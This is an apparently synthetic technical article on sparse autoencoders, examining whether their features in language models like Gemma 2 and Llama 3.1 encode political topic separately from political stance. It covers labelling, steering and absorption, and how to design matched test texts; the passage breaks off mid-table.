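# Do sparse autoencoder features separate political topic from political stance?

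## Political topic, political stance and sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite those activations as a sum of simpler parts called features. A large SAE has millions of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and security holes in code. Other features respond to politics. Researchers would like to use features to monitor what a model is processing or to change what it writes. For political text, both uses depend on whether a feature tracks the issue under discussion, the side the text takes, or a blend of the two.

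Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, lists two labels for feature 15600 in an SAE that Google DeepMind trained on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The labels, both written by language models, are "abortion" and "terms related to abortion and reproductive rights". The words the feature promotes most include "abortion", "abortions" and "miscarriage". A paragraph that activates the feature is probably about abortion, but neither label indicates whether the writer is arguing for legal abortion, arguing against it, or reporting the date of a court hearing. Both labels would fit whether the feature fired equally on all three kinds of paragraph or ten times as strongly on one of them.

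A feature in the larger Gemma 2 27B is even harder to classify. One of its two labels on Neuronpedia is "pro-life advocacy", which is a stance, while the other describes it as firing on words that name or describe the political debate over abortion, which is a topic. Deciding between them requires testing the feature. Most of the direct evidence comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all models from 2024, and later models may well organise politics differently.

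### Topic, stance, partisan side and register

The topic of a text is the issue it discusses, such as abortion or immigration. Its stance is the position it takes on that issue, which can be for, against or neither. Computational linguists have long used these three labels (*Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, 2021). In *Stance Detection* (2023), the political scientist Burnham defines stance more exactly as how an individual would answer a proposition.

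A text can be labelled "for" or "against" only in relation to a specific proposition. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, discuss a debate post with the line "A firearm ban will only cause deaths of innocent citizens." The post is against the proposition that the government should ban guns and for the proposition that citizens should be free to own them. A researcher who replaces the first proposition with the second therefore reverses the label, even though the text is the same.

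Stance also differs from sentiment, the positive or negative emotion in a text. Burnham's example is "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is happy in tone but negative towards Trump. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the reverse case, "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. In a test, a feature that fires on angry prose will look like a stance feature if one side's texts in the sample are angrier.

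Definitions of stance differ in how much they let a reader infer. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) allows a target that the text never mentions, so a tweet that attacks Mitt Romney counts as probably favourable to Barack Obama. Burnham counts only the stance that a document expresses, and he rules out predicting views on abortion from documents that do not discuss it. The narrower rule is better for work on features. The inference from Romney to Obama depends on knowing who belongs to which political camp, so the wider rule makes camp part of the definition of stance, and the two cannot then be tested separately.

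A stance usually belongs to a partisan side, left or right. Daffara and colleagues distinguish a stance, which has a specific target, from an ideology, which is a cluster of aligned opinions across targets. In the United States, opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration are stances on different topics but belong to the same side, so a feature for that side would fire on both.

In the sentence "I have voted Republican all my life, and I want abortion to stay legal," the topic is abortion and the speaker, who is on the right, takes the left-wing stance that it should be legal. Daffara and colleagues warn that facts about an author may not match the perspective in the text. A dataset that labels each text by its author's party would label this sentence "Republican".

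Register, the style and format of a text, such as a numbered list, a press release or attack rhetoric, can change while topic and stance stay the same. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct leftward and then rightward while the model completed the phrase "Repealing Obamacare would". Both completions opposed repeal, but the leftward one was written as a quotation from a Democratic senator, and the rightward one cited a coalition of medical associations.

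### Whose stance it is

A newspaper might print: "Outside the clinic, one protester said that every abortion kills a child." The protester is against abortion, but the newspaper takes no position by reporting the claim. Daffara and colleagues describe an older scheme for annotating opinions that handles this by recording each opinion's topic, claim and holder, who can be the author or somebody the author quotes. A feature that fires on "every abortion kills a child" could be responding to the protester's stance or to vocabulary that one side uses more than the other, so it is poor evidence about the newspaper's stance.

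A model's own stance is separate from the stance of the text it processes. A model can correctly represent an anti-abortion sermon as anti-abortion and then write an even-handed summary of it. To find out which position the model takes, researchers have to look at its answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gave the company's own model, Claude 3 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration and counted how often it picked the anti-abortion or anti-immigration option. Changing a feature while the model answers can therefore provide evidence about the model's stance, whereas a record of which texts activate the feature is evidence about the stance of those texts and the speakers in them.

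### From an activation to a list of features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In Llama 3.1 8B this vector has 4,096 entries. An SAE takes as input the vector after one chosen layer, written $x$.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number per feature. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet, the activation of feature $i$ is

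$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result is a list of activations, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero, which is why people call it a sparse code. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from that code:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector the feature contributes when active, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

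Feature activations cannot be negative, so a single feature cannot represent support as +1 and opposition as -1. Opposition must either have its own feature or appear as a weaker activation of the support feature.

Something has to keep the code sparse. Templeton and colleagues do it with an L1 penalty, a charge on the total amount of activation, so that training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

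averaged over many tokens. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second makes every active feature costly; the constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ closes a loophole, since otherwise the SAE could shrink its activations and lengthen its decoder directions to match. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features this way. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

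Up to about a third of the variance was therefore left in the reconstruction error. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a reconstruction holds strictly less information about a token than the original activation. If part of what a model represents about stance lies in the error, no feature will show it, and someone who searches only the features could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent stance at all.

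The L1 penalty has a side effect: it pulls all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with the TopK method. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

where $z$ is the whole list of activations, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ stacks the encoder weights of all features and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Training then minimises the squared reconstruction error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. The difference can be large in practice. Tam first tried L1 training on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a dictionary of 32,768 features, and more than 27,000 of them fired on the average activation. With TopK and $k = 64$ the codes were sparse.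 The Gemma 2 9B feature from the beginning comes from a further variant, JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a learned threshold.

None of these training objectives contains a term for politics or any other kind of meaning. They reward having few active features, and combining an issue and a stance on it in one feature can leave fewer features active than representing them separately.

### How a feature gets its label

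The features of a trained SAE have no names. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. There are millions of features, too many for people to review, so another language model reads the passages. In the basic method that Peng and colleagues describe, the labelling model receives texts with high activation and texts with low activation and names the concept that the high-activation texts share. Researchers then score the label by having a language model mark which texts in a set contain that concept and checking how well the marks agree with the activations.

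The comparison is the weak point for political features. Feature 15600 is active on 0.214 per cent of tokens, according to Neuronpedia, so low-activation texts drawn from a general corpus will nearly all be about something other than abortion. "Abortion" is then a correct label whichever side's texts activate the feature more. The labelling model never has to explain why one text about abortion activates the feature more than another.

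Scoring does not reliably catch the problem. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high score because the scoring method relied heavily on recall. The label covered every case in which the feature fired, and the method penalized it little for also covering many cases in which the feature did not fire. The label "abortion" would likewise score too high for a feature that fires only on anti-abortion texts.

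Some labelling methods also use the words that a feature promotes. The research group EleutherAI computes these by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. This difference in method may explain why the Gemma 2 27B feature has two labels. "Pro-life advocacy" came from a method that combines 24 tokens around the strongest activation with promoted words, which for this feature include "unborn" and "sanctity". The label about the debate came from an OpenAI method that gives the labelling model pairs of tokens and activation values. It is quite possible that both labels are right, the first about the feature's output and the second about the texts that activate it.

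Labels for the same feature can also disagree about its topic. For a feature in layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia lists both "topics related to abortion rights and related legislative issues" and "women's reproductive health and gender". Neuronpedia's operators acknowledge in *The Residual Stream* that automatic labelling often fails. Anthropic says its automatic labels capture the topics of the texts on which a feature is active, but do not necessarily indicate the feature's direction.

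The labels in Anthropic's study need careful interpretation for this reason. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists all 29 features that the study used. One is labelled "Pro-life, anti-abortion". Another fires for the concept of "immigrants or foreigners taking away jobs from native workers". That feature might also fire when an economist states the claim to rebut it, even though the label sounds like a stance. A third responds to "mentions of" left-wing politics, which are also common in attacks on the left.

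### Linear probes and steering

A linear probe is a simpler tool, and it starts from a label that the researcher supplies. The researcher collects activations for texts with known labels and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

is the estimated probability of one label, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Tam did this with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and the party of each author. The vector $w$ then gives the partisan direction, the direction in activation space that best separates Republican from Democratic tweets in the probe's estimate.

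The usual measure of a probe is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here, it is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At layer 18, Tam's probe reached 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests the probe on tweets it wasn't trained on. A probe on the SAE's sparse code reached 0.911. The difference gives some idea of how much partisan information the SAE loses at that layer.

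A high AUC shows that the activations carry information about party, but not what that information is. If Republicans in the sample tweet more about the border and Democrats more about voting rights, a probe can achieve a high AUC by detecting topic alone. Tam accepts that the direction is, by definition, whatever separates the two sets of tweets.

Feature steering goes the other way and changes the activations while the model generates text. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction,

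$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the feature and a negative one to push against it. In Anthropic's experiments the addition applied to the whole prompt, the user's question included, so it altered how Claude processed the question as well as how it answered. Tam used the same arithmetic with the partisan direction in place of $d_i$, at strengths of 15 to 30 per cent of the length of the activation vector. Tam also ran the opposite operation, ablation, which removes from $x$ whatever component lies along that direction.

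The encoder weights $w_i$ determine which texts activate a feature, but steering uses only the decoder direction $d_i$. Training optimizes the two jointly but does not require them to represent the same content. A feature could therefore activate on any text about abortion, while steering with it pushes the model's answers towards one side.

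## Four ways a dictionary can encode an issue and a side

Suppose a language model reads four paragraphs: one arguing for legal abortion, one against it, one for admitting more immigrants, and one for admitting fewer. An SAE has to reconstruct the model's activations on all four, and its features could encode the issue and the side in at least four ways.

A dictionary with separate features for issue and stance has one feature that fires on both abortion paragraphs and another that fires on both immigration paragraphs. It also has one feature that fires on left-wing positions on any issue and one that fires on right-wing positions on any issue.

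A dictionary with merged features has one feature per paragraph, such as "against abortion", and no feature for abortion in general.

A topic-only dictionary has the two topic features and no feature for stance. Information about stance is either spread thinly over many features that mainly track other things, or lost in the reconstruction error.

A dictionary of party bundles has features that fire on one party's talking points across several issues. A single feature might respond to the anti-abortion paragraph, the anti-immigration paragraph and a defence of gun ownership because the same politicians make all three arguments. Such a feature is easy to mistake for a general right-wing feature, but a right-wing argument on an issue the party seldom discusses, such as water pricing, should activate only the general feature.

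To tell the four apart, a researcher needs a crossed test set, with texts that cover every combination of issue and stance but otherwise match. The table lists what to expect from each kind of dictionary on those texts, under steering, and in the decoder directions.

| Dictionary | Activations on a crossed test set | Steering with one feature | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | Topic features fire equally on both sides of an issue; stance features fire on one side of every issue | A topic feature changes how much the model discusses the issue; a stance feature shifts its answers on all issues | Topic directions lie nearly at right angles to stance directions |
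| Merged features | Each feature fires on one side of one issue | Answers shift on that issue, and on others if the model uses one stance direction for all of them | Features for the same side of different issues point partly the same way if the model uses one stance direction |
| Topic-only | Topic features fire equally on both sides; no feature separates the sides, although a linear probe on the full activations does | No single feature reliably shifts the stance of the answers | The partisan direction lies close to no decoder direction |
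| Party bundles | A feature fires on one party's texts about several issues, but not about all | Answers shift together on the issues in the bundle | A decoder direction has components along several topics and along the partisan direction |

One dictionary can contain all of these. It might have merged features for abortion, which is common in American political text, and only a topic feature for water pricing. The predictions therefore apply to each issue separately.

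### Why sparsity can favour merged features

Let the activation on an anti-abortion text be

$$x = t + s$$

where $t$ is a vector of length 1 for the topic, $s$ is a vector of length 1 for the stance, and the two are at right angles. Separate features with decoder directions $t$ and $s$ rebuild $x$ exactly when each has an activation of 1. A merged feature has the decoder direction $m = (t+s)/\sqrt{2}$, also of length 1, and rebuilds $x$ exactly with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The L1 penalty charges for total activation, so the costs are

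$$1 + 1 = 2 \quad \text{for separate features,} \qquad \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41 \quad \text{for the merged feature.}$$

Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is 29 per cent lower for the merged feature. Under TopK, the merged feature uses one of the $k$ active slots instead of two, which leaves a slot free for something else, such as register.

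Merging does require a larger dictionary. With 12 issues and two sides, a dictionary with separate features needs 14, one for each issue and one for each side. A dictionary with merged features needs 24, one for each pairing of issue and side. The ten extra features are about 0.03 per cent of the 32,768 in Tam's dictionary.

Steering along a merged feature's direction $m$ also moves the activation along the stance direction $s$, 71 per cent as far as steering along $s$ by the same amount. If the model uses the same $s$ for immigration, steering with an "against abortion" feature can shift its answers about immigration, even if the feature never fires on text about immigration.

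An early blog post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, warned that the L1 penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of the individual features. Another early post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, reported such combinations in tiny SAEs, but one of its authors conceded in the comments that the first dataset did not really contain the features the post had claimed, so the SAE was not learning combinations of them.

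The derivation also leaves out neutral texts. A court report may discuss abortion without taking a side, so that $x = t$. A topic feature reconstructs this text with a sparsity penalty of 1. If the opposite stance is $-s$, the two merged features point along $t+s$ and $t-s$, and they can reconstruct $t$ only together, with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$. Merging lowers the penalty by 0.59 on each opinionated text and raises it by 0.41 on each neutral one, so it stops reducing the total penalty once about 59 per cent of the texts on an issue are neutral. Under TopK, the break-even point is 50 per cent, because merging frees one slot on each opinionated text and uses one more on each neutral text.

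Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) illustrate the same drawback with an invented word in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin "sidewalktree" to save words. But that person needs another word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone, which cancels the saving.

Merging also helps little with rare combinations of issue and side. Separate features can together reconstruct a left-wing argument on an issue that usually only the right raises, even if no such text occurred in training. With merged features, that argument needs its own dictionary entry, which would be active so rarely that it would barely reduce the average number of active features. In a dictionary of a few hundred features, using ten extra entries for merged features may do more harm than good even when the combinations are common.

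Finally, texts differ in how strongly they argue. A merged feature fixes the ratio of stance to topic. On a milder text, $x = t + 0.5s$, the feature $m$ therefore leaves a squared error of 0.125 that separate features would avoid. A dictionary can reduce this error by adding merged features with other ratios, but each takes another entry.

Weak stances are also where a topic-only dictionary becomes likely. Let $x = t + bs$, with a small $b$, and give the dictionary separate features. Minimising the squared error plus the L1 penalty sets the activation of the stance feature to

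$$f_s = \max\left(b - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

If $b$ is below $\lambda/2$, the feature stays off and the stance goes into the reconstruction error. TopK has the same effect whenever at least $k$ other features are more active on the token.

### Opposed stances need two features

If a model represents support for abortion as $s$ and opposition as $-s$, a standard SAE needs a feature for each, because its activations cannot be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this constraint either splits what should be one axis into two redundant features or loses one end of it.

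Their remedy, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, with their signs, instead of the $k$ largest. One feature can then be positive for support and negative for opposition. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They trained SAEs on four language models, and AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK at most levels of sparsity. In one steering test, on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, while TopK raised it to 78.2.

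The gain in reconstruction may not be robust. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK reduced reconstruction error by about 30 to 40 per cent on synthetic data, but reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK on both real models tested, a language model and an image model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another signed design, which replaces the fixed $k$ with learned positive and negative thresholds, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

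Signed features would still leave an incentive to merge topic with stance. They reduce the separate dictionary for 12 issues from 14 features to 13, because one signed feature covers both left and right. But an opinionated text still needs two active features in that dictionary, one for its topic and one for its side, while a merged dictionary needs only one. The merged features for and against abortion cannot share a signed feature, because reversing $t+s$ gives $-t-s$, which reverses the topic along with the stance.

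If opposed stances do point in opposite directions, any SAE, signed or not, can fail to recover both from a text that presents them together. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example of two opposed concepts with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The model's activation contains only the difference, 0.2, so their SAE recovers 0.2 for the stronger concept and nothing for the other. Similarly, a news story that sets out the case for abortion and then the case against it could look almost neutral.

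Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE fully recovers the true concepts when they are so rare that two are almost never active at once. Opinionated text breaks that condition because it always has both a topic and a stance.

### Topic features that go silent and features that pick up a side

As researchers enlarge a dictionary, broad features tend to split into narrower ones, such as a "math" feature that might become "algebra" and "geometry". An abortion feature could split by stance, which would produce merged features, but it could just as well split into clinics, court rulings and medical procedures. So splitting alone does not favour any of the four answers.

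Absorption is a less orderly kind of splitting, in which the broad feature survives but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that it occurs when one concept always implies another. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of Gemma 2 9B, the paper identifies a feature that fires on words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder has a small component of the "starts with S" direction, so the feature also supplies the first-letter information when it fires. Removing that component removed most of the "short" feature's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

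As before, this happens because it reduces the number of active features. The word "short" always starts with S, so one active feature can represent both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known concepts and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Opposition to abortion implies the topic of abortion in this way. Absorption would therefore produce an "against abortion" feature that carries both topic and stance, and a general abortion feature that fires on neutral texts but not on anti-abortion ones. A dictionary that treats both sides of all 12 issues like this needs 36 features, a tiny share of its 32,768. If absorption affects only the anti-abortion side, the general feature fires on neutral and pro-choice texts and looks like a pro-choice feature, although its decoder direction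 contains only the topic. Activation and steering evidence would then support different conclusions.

Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a toy SAE with a single feature on data with two concepts. When the second concept occurred only with the first, and in a fifth of its cases, the feature represented the first concept plus some of the second, at about a quarter of the first's strength. This mixture reduces the reconstruction error because the feature partly reconstructs both concepts. When the two concepts tended not to occur together, the feature acquired a negative component of the second, and a stronger L1 penalty did not remove it.

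In political text, hedging can produce party bundles. A campaign speech often covers abortion, immigration and guns, so the stances on those issues are correlated, and a dictionary too small to give each stance its own feature can lower its error by combining them. Hedging could also tilt a topic feature toward one side. If most training texts about border security come from the right, a lone border feature will probably pick up some of the right-wing direction.

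Using a larger dictionary may not be enough to eliminate this problem. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 features to an SAE, training it further and checking whether the old features lost components of the new ones. Hedging fell steeply as they widened the dictionary from 128 features to 65,536, but it never reached zero.

Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt to prevent absorption. They nest a small dictionary inside a larger one, often with several levels, and each level is trained to reconstruct the activation without the levels outside it. If a general abortion feature in the smallest dictionary didn't fire on anti-abortion texts, that dictionary would reconstruct their activations poorly, because it has no more specific feature to compensate.

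The small inner dictionary is narrow, however, so it hedges more. A Matryoshka SAE might keep an abortion feature that fires on both sides, but that feature might still lean towards whichever side wrote more of the training text. The *Feature Hedging* study tried to balance the two faults by giving the inner levels less weight. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one produced better results on most measures than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. Heavier inner levels did better on one measure, which tests how well researchers can remove an unwanted concept, and the study could not fully explain why. This exception matters for political use, where the aim is often to remove stance without removing topic.

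### Themes or single concepts

A disagreement about what features are underlies these faults. Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that features are themes. A topic model is a statistical model that treats each document as a mixture of themes found throughout a collection. In the classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, a theme is a list of words with probabilities, and the model assumes that each word in a document was drawn from one of the document's themes.

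Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors. A document's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, becomes the sum of many small contributions, each along the direction of one theme, plus random noise. They then ask which theme strengths $a$ are most probable given the embedding $D$. With suitable assumptions about how strengths are distributed, the answer minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i a_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

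where the columns of $W$ are the theme directions, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model favours small strengths. This is the SAE objective with an L1 penalty. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are better for discovering what a collection discusses than for steering a model one feature at a time.

On five text collections, another language model rated the SAE themes 77 out of 100 for coherence when they were merged into 50 groups, compared with 70 for the best alternative.

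A "topic" in a topic model need not be an issue, so this is not clear support for topic-only dictionaries. "Unborn", "sanctity" and "murder" could form one theme and "choice", "clinic" and "rights" another, and each theme would then be a merged feature. The derivation also assumes that themes occur independently, but issues and sides are correlated. Girrbach and Akata tested document embeddings, not the token-by-token activations of a chat model, and they acknowledge that embeddings contain sentiment and style, which the features may pick up.

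Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend the contrary view, that a model's representations consist of single concepts, which they call atoms, and that a large enough SAE will find the most common ones. They prove this for dictionaries that activate the right number of features, on data in which each concept in a pair sometimes occurs without the other. Abortion meets that condition because both sides write about it. If only one party ever mentioned an issue, no SAE could separate the topic from that party's stance.

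Their experiments used SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70 per cent of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had close matches in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in large ones. With 512 features, one feature covered nearly all the tested words that begin with "a". With 2,048, narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered many of those words instead, and with 131,072 the general feature returned alongside the narrow ones. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip at medium sizes disappeared, so a tight limit on active features may cause much of the splitting.

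For abortion, this predicts that a dictionary with room for one feature learns the topic with a trace of stance. With room for two, it learns "for abortion" and "against abortion". With room for three and enough active features per token, it learns the topic and a feature for each side. Whether those side features are shared across issues depends on the model. If the model has a distinct direction for each stance on each issue, there is no general left-wing or right-wing feature for even a perfect SAE to learn.

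Other evidence gives less reason to think that each feature represents a single concept. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained further SAEs on the decoder directions of existing ones and found that features of larger SAEs often break down into combinations of features from smaller SAEs. Merged features should break down this way, though Peng, Kleinberg and Garg could reply that those SAEs were still too small or too sparse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data from known features, and their SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so neither result shows what share of political features are single concepts.

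The number of active features may matter more than the size of the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs mix correlated features when too few or too many are active per token, and argues that most SAEs in use have too few. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg similarly think that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet is too high. Their evidence is indirect because it rests on the features around the Golden Gate Bridge feature having similar decoder directions, as merged features with a shared component would. They have tested their theory on embedding models but not yet on the residual stream. If they are right, merged political features in these SAEs could result from the penalty, even if the model itself represents topic and stance separately.

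## Writing test texts that change the side and keep the issue

Political texts that differ only in the side they take are rare, so a researcher has to write most of a crossed test set by hand:

1. Choose at least three issues and state one proposition about each.
2. For each proposition, write texts that are for it, against it and neutral.
3. Match the texts in length, format, the people they name and the key words they use.
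4. Add texts that quote, report or negate a stance.
5. Keep whole issues back for the final test.

### Choosing the issues

If the test texts cover only abortion and immigration, a feature that fires whenever a text argues for permitting something would look left-wing, because the American left takes the more permissive position on both issues. Adding texts about gun ownership would show the error, because the right takes the more permissive position on that issue.

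Those three issues divide Republicans from Democrats. The set also needs an issue that divides each party internally, such as government surveillance, which has critics and defenders in both. If a feature fires on arguments for surveillance but not on arguments against it, it is unlikely to be responding to partisan side.

Tariffs are useful because the Republican position on them has changed. Republican leaders mostly defended free trade in the 1990s, but the party turned towards tariffs under Donald Trump. A researcher can present the same argument for tariffs as a speech from 1995 and as a speech from 2025. A feature for support of tariffs should fire equally on both, while a feature for the Republican side should fire more on the later one, if the model represents the date. Speakers who break with their party, such as a Republican who wants abortion to stay legal, provide a similar test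 within a single issue.

Testing a feature on issues that were not used to find it guards against choosing one that passed by chance. Suppose the researcher has six texts for a proposition and six against, and searches Tam's dictionary of 32,768 features for one that is more active on every text of one side than on any text of the other. There are 924 ways to pick six texts out of twelve, so a feature unrelated to stance, but with a different activation on each text, passes with probability 2/924. If every feature were like this, about 71 would pass by chance. Because the codes are sparse, most features are zero on any given text, so the true number is lower, but it is unlikely to be zero.

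Writing more texts soon makes such coincidences rare, but it does not help with habits of wording that run through all the texts on an issue. Testing on a new issue helps with those. The researcher could use texts on abortion, guns and surveillance to pick candidate features and thresholds, and then test them on immigration. A feature must pass this test to count as generally right-wing. An "against abortion" feature should fail because it merges topic and stance, so features of that kind need a separate check on new texts about their own issue.

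### A worked set for abortion and immigration

The propositions here are that the legal limit for abortion should be 20 weeks rather than 12, and that the yearly immigration limit should be 20,000 visas rather than 12,000.

| Stance | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| For | Bill A would set the abortion limit at 20 weeks and Bill B at 12. Senators should pass Bill A. The vote is on Tuesday. | Bill A would set the immigration limit at 20,000 visas and Bill B at 12,000. Senators should pass Bill A. The vote is on Tuesday. |
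| For | Bill A would set the abortion limit at 12 weeks and Bill B at 20. Senators should pass Bill B. The vote is on Tuesday. | Bill A would set the immigration limit at 12,000 visas and Bill B at 20,000. Senators should pass Bill B. The vote is on Tuesday. |
| Against | Bill A would set the abortion limit at 12 weeks and Bill B at 20. Senators should pass Bill A. The vote is on Tuesday. | Bill A would set the immigration limit at 12,000 visas and Bill B at 20,000. Senators should pass Bill A. The vote is on Tuesday. |
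| Against | Bill A would set the abortion limit at 20 weeks and Bill B at 12. Senators should pass Bill B. The vote is on Tuesday. | Bill A would set the immigration limit at 20,000 visas and Bill B at 12,000. Senators should pass Bill B. The vote is on Tuesday. |
| Neutral | Any of the four texts above, with "read" in place of "pass" | Any of the four texts above, with "read" in place of "pass" |

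Within each issue, the texts for and against contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can do no better than chance. Neither the limit Bill A sets nor the bill the writer supports reveals the stance on its own, so a feature that separates the two sides must depend on both. The neutral texts keep the word "should", because otherwise a feature for recommendations of any kind would seem to respond to political opinions.

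Every version ends with the same sentence, "The vote is on Tuesday." A language model computes its activations for each token from that token and the ones before it, so if a feature's activation on this sentence differs between two versions, the difference must come from the earlier sentences. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because stance helps little in predicting words about a date, and the model may no longer represent it by the final sentence.

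The same template works for guns, with a magazine limit of 20 or 12 rounds, and for surveillance, with a data storage limit of 20 or 12 months.

These texts are very plain, however, and a feature for anti-abortion rhetoric may need some rhetoric before it fires. The set therefore also needs ordinary prose, such as letters to a newspaper, in which exact matching is impossible and the other controls matter more:

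- Length matters because a longer text has more tokens on which a feature can fire, which tends to raise its highest activation.
- If only one side's texts are numbered lists, a feature for lists will seem to have a side. Tam found a format feature that looked Republican.
- A letter that names Nancy Pelosi or Donald Trump brings a party in with the name, whatever the letter argues.
- If opponents of abortion use the word "abortion" five times per letter and supporters use it once, a pure topic feature will fire more on the opponents' letters.

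Texts that quote or report a stance can test whose opinion a feature tracks. One version can read "A caller said that senators should pass Bill A", a second can add "The caller is right", and a third can add "The caller is wrong" instead. A feature that fires equally on all three is responding to the caller's claim, or just to its wording, rather than to the writer's opinion.

Negation should also be balanced between the sides. Peng and colleagues list a feature for "phrases emphasizing negation or absence" from an SAE trained on congressional speeches. If only the texts against immigration contain the word "not", that feature will look like opposition to immigration. "Senators should pass Bill A, not Bill B" and "Senators should pass Bill B, not Bill A" avoid the problem because both contain the same negation.

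### Loaded words

Some words identify an issue and hint at a side. "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" refer to the same people, but Americans on the left tend to use the first phrase and those on the right the second. "Unborn child" shows that a text is about pregnancy, and in an argument about abortion law, the person using it usually opposes abortion.

Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, studied how word vectors handle such pairs. They used word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Many of their pairs, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", came from a report that prescribed wording favourable to Republicans. In vectors trained on partisan news, "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96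 out of a maximum of 1. But party also shaped the vectors. In a version trained on congressional speeches, 76 per cent of the ten nearest neighbours of strongly partisan words were words that the same party used more.

Webson and colleagues then trained networks to split each vector into a part for what the word refers to and a part for its partisan connotation. In a search engine using the original vectors, 57 per cent of the results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. Using only the reference part made the results almost balanced, but the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 78 to 37 per cent in a check on ten queries. Removing the party signal seems to have removed much of the topic too. A modern language model has more scope to represent the two separately, since its activations for a word depend on the sentence around it.

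A test set can separate a loaded phrase from its usual stance by putting the phrase in the mouths of both sides.

| Phrase | Usual stance | Opposite stance |
|---|---|---|
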